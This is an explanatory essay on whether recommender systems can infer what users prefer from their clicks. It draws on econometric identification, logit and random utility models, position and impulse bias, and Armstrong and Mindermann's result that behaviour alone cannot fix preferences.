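# Can recommender systems tell what users prefer from how they choose?

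## What does it mean for a user's preferences to be identifiable?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for a particular user. Online shops, music services and social networks use recommender systems because they have far more items than anyone could look through. To choose among these items, the system has to estimate what the user wants. It mostly does this without asking, by relying on engagement, which is use that the platform can observe, such as clicks, viewing time and session length. Whether these records can show what people prefer, and not only what they do, is a problem of inference. Economists and statisticians developed most of the vocabulary for this problem long before ranked feeds existed.

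### From logged behaviour to a ranking

A user model is a mathematical account of how a user's actions arise from preferences and circumstances. In most working systems it is a scoring function. In the usual method, described in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), the platform fits this function to the logs of many users to predict how likely a user is to engage with an item in a given context, such as the time of day or the device. It then shows the highest-scoring items in descending order. One classic version, matrix factorization, assigns each user a vector $p$ and each item a vector $q$, typically of 20 to 100 numbers, and uses the inner product $p^\top q$ as the score. The fitting procedure sets all these numbers from past interactions, without anyone deciding in advance that one of them stands for a taste for horror films.

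The social network X publishes much of its feed code, which makes the later steps easy to follow. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version. When a user opens the main feed, that code gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, scores each by the engagement it is likely to get, filters out the stale, already seen or unsafe ones, and mixes the rest with advertisements. Newer code follows much the same plan. According to the documentation from X (2026), a neural network reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts the probability of fifteen different actions on each post, from liking it to blocking its author. The score is a weighted sum,

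$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$. The weights $w_a$ are positive for actions such as likes and shares and negative for blocks, mutes and reports.

Every term in that sum is a forecast of behaviour. The forecasts tell us about preferences only if we read a high score as a sign that the post is good for the user. That reading relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer, which economists trace to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. The assumption is common in research and industry. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that "behavior is treated as truth." Khosrowi and Beck (2026) go further in *Like It or Not*, arguing that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

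Platforms make some corrections to what they infer from clicks. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) reproduces a simplified scoring formula that gives a predicted share a weight of 10, a comment 3, a like 1, and the probability that the item is clickbait −10. Somebody added the clickbait penalty by hand, having judged that clicks on such items overstate how much users want them. That judgement may well be right, but it was based on something other than the clicks.

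### One user, several explanations

Suppose an app repeatedly shows a user two links side by side in random order, one to celebrity gossip and one to a long news report. The user clicks the gossip 80% of the time. Perhaps they like gossip more and sometimes pick the report through inattention. Or perhaps they would rather read the report, but click the gossip on impulse and regret it afterwards. A model that predicts the 80% click rate is equally accurate in both cases. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for situations like this, where the real goal is a mental state that nobody has measured and that must be inferred from behaviour.

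The regretful reader is plausible. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a user to a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. There is also some experimental support from a study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, cited by Brown, which let people set screen-time limits that they could not easily override. No one paid participants to use the limits, but 78% set binding ones and kept them through the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day. People who set such limits presumably do not think all their time on the phone is well spent, though this is little evidence about any particular click.

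Stating the problem exactly requires splitting the user model into utility and a decision rule. *Utility* is a number for how much an item serves the user's preferences, by whatever standard the model adopts. The *decision rule*, which some papers call a planner, is the process that turns utilities into actions, including any errors. These errors can be *noise*, which is random variation in choice that favours no option systematically, or *bias*, which is a systematic gap between what a user chooses and what the user's preferences favour.

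Brown gives an example that includes both noise and bias. Someone scrolling a feed skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy videos of that sort, or may think them a waste of time but have found this one eye-catching. The viewer may also have hated the video and watched anyway, or not watched at all because a spouse had started talking. The spouse's interruption is noise, since it could have come during any video. An eye-catching opening is a source of bias because it favours the same kind of video every time.

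*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) lists several biases from psychology and economics that matter for recommenders, including framing, anchoring and position bias, the tendency to click items near the top of a list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) build position bias into a simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their simulated users multiply the utility they expect from an item by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is its place in the list, and pick the item with the largest product. An item in second place therefore needs about 1.74 times the expected utility of the item above it to be chosen instead. In the gossip example, the shuffling controls for position, so any remaining bias relates to the gossip itself.

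Calling the pull of gossip a bias assumes that it doesn't reflect what the user really prefers. One could argue that the urge belongs to the user just as much as the wish to be well informed does. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such a person could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat those of the patient, long-run self as the actual ones. This is a normative assumption, meaning one about which behaviour or judgement reflects the user's real preference, and behaviour alone cannot establish it. The rest of the gossip example uses the same convention, so the preferred link is the one the user would choose on reflection.

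### What the 80% leaves open

Write $u$ for the utilities and $d$ for the decision rule. Together they fix the probability distribution of everything the platform can observe:

$$P = F(u, d).$$

The platform sees $P$, or rather a sample from it. It never sees $u$ or $d$ separately. In the gossip example $P$ comes down to a single number, 0.8, and a very simple decision rule is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that in each pairing the user clicks the gossip on impulse with probability $b$. When the impulse does not strike, the user's attention lapses with probability $n$, and the user in effect flips a coin. Otherwise the user clicks the preferred link. So $b$ measures bias and $n$ measures noise, and the share of gossip clicks is

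$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)\,n \quad \text{if the user prefers gossip,}$$

$$b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)\,n \quad \text{if the user prefers the report.}$$

Quite different users come out at the same figure:

| Preferred link | Impulse $b$ | Lapse $n$ | Gossip clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Gossip | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80% |
| News report | 0.75 | 0.4 | 80% |
| News report | 0.8 | 0 | 80% |

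Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same distribution of observable data, as all four rows do here. A quantity is *identifiable* if, given the model's assumptions, that distribution determines it uniquely. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the concept in econometrics, formulates this as the requirement that no two different values of the quantity be observationally equivalent. The user's preference between gossip and news is therefore not identifiable in this model.

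That is due to bias, not noise. If $b$ is zero, noise from lapses of attention can pull the share of gossip clicks towards 50%, but a user who prefers the report still clicks gossip at most half the time. An 80% share would then show that the user prefers gossip.

The 80% click rate on gossip still limits what the impulse rate $b$ can be. In this model, $b$ lies between 0 and 0.6 if the user prefers gossip and between 0.6 and 0.8 if the user prefers the report, so it can't be 0.9, for example. The impulse rate is therefore *partially identified*, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of possible values but not to one.

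By the same algebra, if we assume that impulse accounts for fewer than 60% of clicks, we can conclude that this user prefers gossip. That conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption, which needs support from evidence other than these clicks. If we instead allow any decision rule, the clicks don't constrain the user's utilities at all, because a rule that picks gossip 80% of the time regardless of utilities would also fit them.

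### More data, or different data

Billions of clicks can solve a platform's *estimation* problem but not its *identification* problem. Estimation error is the gap between a sample and the distribution behind it, and more data shrinks it as long as the user's habits don't change in the meantime. After 25 pairings, a 95% confidence interval for the user's true click rate runs from about 64% to 96%. After 10,000 pairings, it runs from 79.2% to 80.8%. An identification problem remains even when the distribution is fully known. Lewbel asks whether we would know the quantity we are after if we knew the whole population from which the data come. For the gossip reader, we would not. With infinitely many pairings, the platform would know the 80% click rate exactly, but all four rows of the table would fit it as well as before.

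Mistaking an identification problem for an estimation problem is harmful because the mistake is hard to notice. The confidence interval shrinks and the forecasts come true, even while a recommender that treats clicks as preferences keeps showing gossip to a user who may want it to stop.

Economists had noticed the problem by 1915, when, as Lewbel recounts, Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards when demand curves should slope down, was really a supply curve. Demand had shifted from period to period, so the recorded prices and quantities traced out the supply curve. More records of the same kind would have made the estimate of that curve more precise without revealing the demand curve. In the textbook version, it helps to have another variable, such as income, that shifts demand but not supply. The way prices and quantities change with income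 then reveals the slope of supply.

Whether a person's preferences are identifiable therefore depends on what the platform records and what the model assumes. Lewbel stresses that some model is necessary even in a randomized experiment. A quantity that can't be identified from clicks alone may become identifiable once the platform also has ratings or return visits, or once there is a good reason to restrict the decision rule.

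### Utilities, rankings and the best item

How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a function of a model's parameters as identifiable if it has the same value in every observationally equivalent version of the model, which can be true even when the parameters themselves are not identifiable. Three such targets matter for a recommender, listed here from hardest to easiest to identify: the exact utilities, the ranking of the items, and the best item to show. The utilities determine the ranking, and the ranking determines the best item, but neither holds in reverse.

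Even someone who knows $b$ and $n$ precisely cannot recover exact utilities in the gossip model. The decision rule depends only on which link the user prefers, so a user who values gossip at 10 and news at 2 clicks exactly like one who values them at 6 and 5. Recovering strength of preference requires a decision rule in which it affects behaviour, for instance one where users choose more consistently when the options differ more in value to them.

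A user's choices can sometimes identify their favorite item without identifying their full ranking. Suppose the app adds a third link, a two-minute news summary, and the user picks it over the long report 95% of the time and over gossip 70% of the time. The rates of impulse and lapse may differ from pair to pair, and we assume only that impulse, where it operates, favors gossip. Impulse then doesn't affect the choice between the summary and the long report, so the user prefers the summary. The user also prefers the summary to gossip, because a user who preferred gossip would click it at least half the time, and this one clicks it 30% of the time. The summary is therefore the user's favorite. The order of the other two remains unknown, but a recommender with one slot to fill doesn't need it. This conclusion depends on the assumption that impulse favors gossip. If short items of every kind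 tempt this user, the summary's click rates are much weaker evidence that the user prefers it.

Recommender researchers have moved from the harder target towards the easier ones. Chaney and colleagues note that systems in practice have to rank items, and that Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But as Said and colleagues point out, popular ranking methods still rely on the assumption that a small set of clicks reveals the true order of a user's preferences.

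Knowing the best item is not always enough either. A feed has many slots, so the order of the remaining items also matters. The user can also close the app, an option that never appears among the links. Kleinberg and colleagues give this option its own utility in their model of browsing sessions, where an impulsive "system 1" can keep a user scrolling after the forward-looking "system 2" would prefer to stop. The news summary may be the best of the three links and still be worth less to this user than closing the app, and choices between pairs of links contain no information about that comparison.

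## What can a standard choice model recover from clicks?

Most statistical work on choice uses a model in which people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger, unlike in the gossip example. Transport and marketing researchers rely on this model, and machine learning researchers use it under another name.

### From random utility to the logit formula

In a *random utility model*, what an item is worth to a user varies from moment to moment. When the user chooses, item $i$ has the value

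$$U_i = u_i + \sigma g_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the item's utility, $g_i$ is a random draw and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise. The user picks the item with the highest $U_i$. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, mention several readings of the random part. The user may misperceive the options, or the user's tastes may fluctuate. If the data pool many people, the randomness may also stand for differences between them that nobody recorded.

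The logit model is the most widely used version. Its assumptions, as Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, lists them, are that the draws are independent and that all of them follow the same extreme value distribution. In its standard form, also known as the Gumbel distribution, a draw falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The choice probabilities follow in a few lines. Suppose item $i$'s draw comes out at $x$. The user then picks $i$ if every other draw $g_j$ falls below $x + (u_i - u_j)/\sigma$. Multiplying those probabilities together, weighting by the density of $x$ and substituting $t = e^{-x}$ gives

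$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-tS}\,dt = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{(u_j - u_i)/\sigma},$$

which rearranges to the logit formula:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\sigma}}.$$

The psychologist Duncan Luce had reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. Under Luce's choice axiom, as stated in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), the probability of choosing an option from a menu equals the probability that the choice falls within a smaller menu containing that option, times the probability of choosing the option from the smaller menu alone. Equivalently, the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. If every option also has some chance of selection, each has a positive weight and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight. Writing the weights as $e^{u_i/\sigma}$ gives the logit formula. Train (2012), in *Logit*, credits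 Marley with showing that extreme value noise leads to the formula and McFadden with proving the converse in 1974.

In machine learning the formula is called *Boltzmann rationality*, usually with $\beta = 1/\sigma$ in place of the noise scale. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes $\beta$ as a "rationality parameter": choices are completely random when it is zero and approach the best option every time as it grows. The name is slightly misleading, because a user with a high $\beta$ is rational only if noise is the only thing that makes their choices depart from their utility.

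### Utility in units of noise

The logit probabilities stay the same if we add the same constant to every utility, or if we multiply every utility and the noise scale $\sigma$ by ten. A platform can therefore recover only differences in utility divided by $\sigma$.

Suppose a user picks A over B 88% of the time. For two items, the formula gives

$$\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sigma} = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2.$$

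This user's choices fit a difference of 2 with a noise scale of 1, but they fit a difference of 20 with a noise scale of 10 equally well. A second user picks A 62% of the time, for a ratio of about 0.5. This user may have weaker preferences, say a difference of 0.5 with a noise scale of 1, or may care as much as the first user (a difference of 2) and click more erratically, with a noise scale of 4. Software usually sets $\sigma$ to 1 by convention, so that value is not evidence about the user.

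The model can still recover some information about the strength of a single user's preferences. If the ratio is 2 for A against B and 0.5 for B against C, and the noise is the same in both pairs, then the first gap is four times the second. We can't compare gaps between users this way. A platform that sets $\sigma$ to 1 for everybody and adds up the resulting utilities gives the second user's preference a quarter of the weight of the first's, even if the users differ only in that the second browses on a crowded train.

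Since only differences in utility count, any option can serve as the zero point. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) uses the option of ignoring the recommendations, which choices between pairs of links leave out. In its model, popular items have the same positive utility for everyone, while a fraction $p$ of users, the niche fans, value niche items at $(1-p)/p$ and the rest value them at $-1$. If $p = 0.1$, a niche item is worth 9 to a niche fan. Suppose a popular item is worth 1. If the platform shows a niche fan two popular items, the fan clicks one of them 84% of the time. If it shows two niche items, the fan clicks one over 99.9% of the time. Clicks go up by less than a fifth, but the expected utility of the visit rises from about 1.9 to 9.7. Once the click rate is close to its ceiling, further gains in utility hardly change it, so a platform would need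 a very large sample to estimate those gains, even though they are identifiable in principle. Comparing the fan's utility with other users' also requires the model's assumption that everyone's noise has the same scale.

### When the ranking survives

Recovering only the order of the items requires much weaker assumptions than the logit model makes. A user picks A over B when the noise in B's favour, $\sigma(g_B - g_A)$, is smaller than $u_A - u_B$. Suppose that this noise difference has a median of zero and that every interval next to zero, on either side, has positive probability. Then A wins more than half the time exactly when $u_A$ is larger than $u_B$. The condition holds whenever the two draws are independent and come from the same continuous distribution with no gaps, even if the noise scale varies from pair to pair or from hour to hour. The user at 62% and the user at 88% therefore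 both prefer A, but the platform needs more clicks to be confident of this for the user at 62%.

Whether a user clicks the preferred item more often depends on the median of the noise, so an average of zero is not enough to guarantee it. Suppose a user values the report 1 unit more than the gossip. The noise adds 2 units to the gossip's side 80% of the time and subtracts 8 the other 20%. It averages zero, yet the user clicks the gossip 80% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the possibility of such lopsided noise to argue that choices imply nothing about preferences without some assumption about the noise's distribution, and that choices alone cannot test that assumption.

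Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. People tend to decide faster when the options are further apart in value, so in this example the rare choices of the report, where the momentary gap is 9, should be quick, and the frequent choices of gossip, where it is 1, should be slow. Suppose a user picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $p > 1/2$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of $x$-choices and $y$-choices that take no longer than $t$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if

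$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for all } t,$$

then $x$ has at least as high a utility as $y$, whatever the shape of the noise. In words, the less popular choice must not be too much faster than the popular one. A platform could log these times, though on a phone they would also include interruptions and slow connections.

Inferring preferences from menus of more than two items requires stronger assumptions than inferring them from pairs. Suppose three videos each have a utility of 0 and almost no noise, and a fourth has a utility of −1 and noise spread evenly between −10 and 10. Paired with any one of the others, the fourth video gets 45% of the clicks. On a screen with all four, it still gets 45%, and the others get about 18% each. A platform that ranked the videos by their share of those clicks would put the worst one first. Logit excludes this case by assuming that every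 item has the same noise distribution. That assumption may fit poorly when a feed mixes familiar series with videos that delight a user on some days and bore them on others.

### Adding a bias

All of this supposes that only noise separates utility from choice. Now add a term $b_i$ for the bias towards item $i$, from a lurid thumbnail, say, or a slot at the top of the screen:

$$U_i = u_i + b_i + \sigma g_i.$$

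The logit formula is the same as before, with $u_i + b_i$ in place of $u_i$. Clicks therefore let a platform recover differences in $u + b$, in units of noise, but not separate $u$ from $b$. If a user clicks gossip over the report 88% of the time and the noise scale is 1, then $u + b$ is 2 higher for the gossip. The user might like the gossip better by 2, with no difference in bias, or like the report better by 1 while bias favors the gossip by 3. Both explanations predict the same clicks whenever the two links are paired.

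This is a more serious failure than confusing utility with noise scale, because an unnoticed $b$ can reverse the order of a user's utilities, while a wrong $\sigma$ only rescales them. Response times don't obviously help, because if impulse makes the gossip more attractive at the moment of choice, it presumably makes the decision faster too. Knowing a limit on the bias does help, as in the gossip model. If the bias gives gossip an advantage of less than 2 units of noise, this user really prefers gossip.

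Removing the bias directly would require knowing what a user would click by default. Pitis discusses a related variant of Boltzmann rationality in which the probability of an action $a$ with value $Q_a$ is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta Q_a}$, where $\pi_0$ is a reference distribution, a kind of default behaviour. Taking logarithms turns $\pi_0(a)$ into an added term, $\log \pi_0(a)$, which plays the same part as $b$. Engineers who train language models on human feedback use this form with an earlier version of their own model as $\pi_0$, so they can compute the term and subtract it. The operator of a feed can't do the same because it has no record of a user's default clicks.

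### Noisy people or different tastes?

Combining choices from many users creates another ambiguity. If each user chooses once and 62% pick A, every user might have a 0.62 probability of picking A, or 62% might always pick it and the rest never. Asking everyone twice would separate these cases, because a user's two choices would agree 53% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, report that with one choice per person, the data barely determine estimates of how people differ in practice. Recommender systems rarely have this problem because they log many choices by the same person.

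But repeated choices do not separate strength of taste from noise, and researchers have disputed whether anything in ordinary choice data can. The usual model for letting people differ is the *mixed logit*, which gives each person their own weights on attributes such as price and quality. By the late 2000s, Louviere and others were arguing that much of this apparent variation in taste was variation in noise, with some people choosing more randomly than others. Fiebig and colleagues built a model that allows for both kinds of variation and fitted it to ten survey experiments, on topics from medical tests to pizza delivery. On two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model that lets the amount of noise vary between people beat the standard mixed logit in all ten.

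The better fit doesn't establish that people differ in how noisily they choose. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that varying noise is observationally equivalent to scaling all of a person's tastes up or down together. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), Hess and Rose argued that the model fits better because multiplying a random taste by a random scale produces a more flexible distribution, which improves the fit whether or not anyone's noise differs.

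Hess and Rose tested this on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between travel routes that differed in time and cost. When they gave tastes a normal distribution, letting the noise scale vary randomly between people improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 300 points for one extra parameter. They then gave tastes a lognormal distribution, which stays lognormal when multiplied by a lognormal scale. Starting from a model with uncorrelated tastes for time and cost, letting the noise scale vary improved the fit by 136.4 points. Keeping the scale fixed and letting the two tastes be correlated improved it by 136.1. These two models are mathematically equivalent, and the small gap comes from the simulation used in fitting. The data therefore support equally well that some people choose more randomly and that people who care more about time also care more about cost, though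 earlier researchers would have taken the 300-point improvement as proof that noise varies.

I found no later result that overturns this. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extend the argument to several newer models and conclude that none of them separates noise scale from other causes of correlated tastes.

Outside information can help separate differences in noise from differences in taste. A researcher can link the noise scale to something measured about the person or the choice, an older practice that Hess and Rose find in work such as Swait and Louviere (1993) and exempt from their criticism. Suppose the same user picks A over B 88% of the time in the morning and 62% late at night. If the user's tastes do not change with the hour, the noise is about four times as large at night. The researcher cannot confirm that assumption from the clicks, since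 the user may want different things at night. Another option is to assume that everyone shares one particular taste. If everybody dislikes a ten-second advertisement equally, then differences in how consistently people avoid it measure differences in noise.

### Near-duplicates

Under logit, the odds of choosing item A over item B are $e^{(u_A - u_B)/\sigma}$, whatever else is on the screen. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts that Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960 because a near-duplicate of one option should not take probability proportionally from all the others. Heckman (2023), in *Conditional Logit Models*, gives the textbook example of a commuter who can travel by car or bus. If the commuter drives half the time and the bus company then repaints half its red buses blue, logit with equal utilities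 predicts that the car and each colour of bus will get a third of the trips. Each new colour lowers the car's share again.

Feeds contain many near-duplicates, like the red and blue buses. Suppose a user, offered one gossip clip and one news report, picks the gossip 60% of the time. The platform then shows the report alongside ten nearly identical gossip clips. The user still picks the report 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over the clips, 6% each. A platform that fits logit to this second set of choices will estimate that the report is worth $\ln(40/6) \approx 1.9$ units of noise more than any clip. This ranking is wrong even without any bias, because the user prefers gossip when only two items are on offer.

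The user has not done anything irrational either. The user may be in the mood for gossip 60% of the time, and that mood raises the value of all ten clips together. At every moment the user picks the best item available, and only the assumption of independent noise fails. Pooling clicks from people with different tastes can have the same effect. If half of all users favour gossip over news by 9 to 1, the other half favour news by 9 to 1, and all of them obey Luce's axiom, the two links get equal shares overall. After the platform adds a second gossip link as attractive as the first, news gets 44% of clicks and each gossip link gets 28%, so the odds of news over the original gossip link change from even to about 3 to 2.

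Modellers can relax the property in several ways. *Nested logit* groups similar items so that they compete mainly with each other, and in Heckman's derivation, adding a perfect duplicate then doesn't reduce the car's chance of being chosen. *LESS is More* (2020) describes another approach, in which the person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. Both approaches require someone to decide which items count as similar.

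A violation of *regularity*, the rule that adding an item never makes an existing item more likely to be chosen, would be more informative. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* note that mixed logit can violate the independence property but always satisfies regularity. No random utility model with fixed values can explain a new item raising the click rate of an old one. Even then, the user may not be making a mistake, because the new item can carry information about the old one, as when a glowing review appears next to the film it discusses.

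### Noise and the concentration of recommendations

Noise also affects what platforms show, because they must act on a limited number of clicks. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies a platform whose only objective is its users' welfare. A minority share $\alpha$ of users prefers niche content and the rest prefer mainstream content. The platform knows $\alpha$ and the distribution of the noise, observes one noisy signal per user, and recommends the type of content that user is more likely to prefer. Users get a utility of 1 from the type they prefer and 0 from the other.

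Noise can favour either the majority or the minority. Haupt proves that the niche share of recommendations can be anything from zero to $2\alpha$, depending on the structure of the noise. With pure noise the share is zero, because the platform recommends what most people like to everyone. For an example of the upper end, suppose 10% of users are niche fans ($\alpha = 0.1$) who all send the signal "niche", and an equal number of mainstream users send it by mistake. Anyone who sends it is then equally likely to be of either type. If the platform resolves such ties in favour of niche content, it recommends niche content to 20% of users. These include every niche fan, as well as one in nine mainstream users, who get the wrong content.

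When the noise is symmetric, so that the two groups' signals are mirror images of each other, the niche share can never exceed $\alpha$. Haupt's main example is a signal that averages 0 for niche fans and 1 for everyone else, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\kappa$. The platform recommends niche content when the signal falls below

$$x^* = \tfrac{1}{2} + \kappa^2 \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

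With $\alpha = 10\%$, the cut-off moves down quickly as the noise grows:

| Noise $\kappa$ | Niche share of recommendations | Niche fans who get niche content | Others who get mainstream content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 46% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 4% | 99.7% |

Almost all the harm from the noise falls on the minority. The overall share of niche recommendations can also hide the problem. Haupt constructs a symmetric case in which half the niche fans get the wrong content, yet the niche share is exactly $\alpha$ because mainstream users receive the niche recommendations that the fans miss.

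Whether real noise is symmetric is an empirical question. Niche fans might well send clearer signals than other users if they seek out their favourites deliberately. In the Gaussian case, at least, more data per user would solve the problem. Averaging sixteen independent signals cuts $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.25 and raises the niche share from 0.8% to 9.8%. Averaging does not remove a bias that all sixteen signals share, as would happen if niche fans tend to click mainstream items on impulse.

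## Can enough behavioural data settle what a user wants?

Even complete behavioural data can't settle what a user wants without an assumption about how the user decides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. A platform has less data than that, even if it varies the feed, follows users for years, and combines their clicks with their searches, purchases and cancelled subscriptions.

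### Any preferences fit any behaviour

In their setting, a *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the person's action in each state of the world. The state can include the items on the screen, the hour and the person's whole browsing history. A *reward function* $R$ gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, and plays the part of utility. A *planner* $p$ is a decision rule, written as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the observed policy if together they produce it:

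$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and wants to find the reward function $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner $p$ that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, much like the decision rule that picks gossip 80% of the time regardless of utilities. The theorem uses policies without randomness, but a reader who clicks gossip 80% of the time still fits if the state includes whatever determines each choice.

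Varying the feed doesn't help by itself. In the usual version of this problem, where the person is assumed to choose optimally, several reward functions may fit the behaviour in one environment, but watching the person in enough other environments removes most of the ambiguity. Here $\pi$ already describes the person's behaviour in every environment, so further observation adds no information. An experiment can separate liking from bias only if something also restricts the decision rule. The same is true of questionnaires, because filling one in is an action, and for any reward function and any set of answers, some decision rule would produce those answers from that reward function.

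Bayesian inference needs a restriction too. To update on the policy, the observer must know how probable it is under each reward function,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and this has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the prior probability of each planner.

### Habit, greed and self-defeat

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy, because each one simply copies the policy into the planner or the reward function. Applied to the gossip reader, they look like this:

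| Explanation | Decision rule | Utility | What would serve the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Follow the policy, whatever the utilities | 0 for everything | Any feed, since nothing matters to the user |
| Greed | Take the action with the highest immediate utility | 1 for whatever the user clicks, 0 for the rest | More of whatever the user clicks |
| Self-defeat | Take the action with the lowest immediate utility | −1 for whatever the user clicks, 0 for the rest | Anything the user would not click |

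The greedy explanation applies revealed preference to each click separately, so whichever the reader clicks on a given evening, gossip or the report, was the right choice that evening. A platform that optimises predicted clicks behaves as if this were true. Hardly anyone would believe the self-defeating explanation, but no click could be evidence against it.

How much could a recommender lose by picking the wrong explanation? Let $V_R(f)$ be the total utility that feed $f$ gives a user with reward function $R$. The *regret* of $f$ is how far it falls short of the best feed for that user:

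$$\text{Reg}(f, R) = \max_g V_R(g) - V_R(f).$$

Now compare this user with one who behaves identically but has the opposite reward function, $-R$. The best feed for one is the worst for the other, so the two regrets add up to a fixed amount:

$$\text{Reg}(f, R) + \text{Reg}(f, -R) = \max_g V_R(g) - \min_g V_R(g).$$

The right-hand side is the largest regret any feed could cause the user with reward function $R$, and at least one of the two regrets must be at least half of it. Since the behaviour fits both users, no feed can guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Suppose a feed has one slot, which can show gossip or news. One is worth 1 to the user and the other −1, but we don't know which is which. Always showing gossip risks a regret of 2. Choosing by coin flip lowers the worst-case expected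 regret to 1, the lowest the bound allows.

These are worst cases, and the bound doesn't show how likely they are. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for learning from an archive of past behaviour. If two possible worlds produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive grows. Reliable statements from the person, experiments, or a justified restriction on the possible worlds can each distinguish the two worlds. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has the results of every experiment and questionnaire, so only the restriction could help.

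### Why not prefer the simplest explanation?

Habit and self-defeat look like contrived explanations, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But given a program for the policy, each degenerate explanation needs only a few more lines. For habit, the planner is "ignore the reward function and run this program". For greed, the reward function is "run this program and score 1 if the action matches". All three explanations are therefore close to the minimum possible length.

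Negation causes a second problem. If we reverse every utility in the true pair and have the planner reverse them back before using them, behaviour stays the same and the program barely grows. So for an account in which the reader values news but has a weakness for gossip, there is another of about the same length in which every utility has the opposite sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full decision rule would have to specify how large this effect is, for which people, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations need none of this detail, because under habit and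 greed the user never makes a mistake, and under self-defeat the user makes an equally bad one at every step.

The proofs about degenerate and negated pairs hold only for programming languages in which the operations involved are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, and that one could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0. Even a pair whose complexity is close to the minimum can be much less probable than the simplest pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of ten bits makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another. A language with a short word for "seek" and none for "avoid" would make the negated pair less probable, but because of how the language was designed rather than anything the user did.

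The claim that the true pair is more complex is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They give good reasons to think that the true pair is complicated, but the claim requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, and that program may also be very long. Perhaps the program computes what the person likes and then distorts it, because brains do roughly that. The true explanation would then be about as simple as any other, though it would still have its negated twin.

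This argument does not equally undermine physicists' division of the world into laws and initial conditions. Someone could write a degenerate version in which the laws contain the entire history of the universe, but physicists can test a division by what it predicts about experiments they haven't yet done. The same kind of test can't select a planner $p$ and reward function $R$, because every compatible pair makes the same predictions about everything the person would ever do. A platform that only wants to forecast clicks can use any pair, but the choice matters if it wants to serve $R$ and discard $p$.

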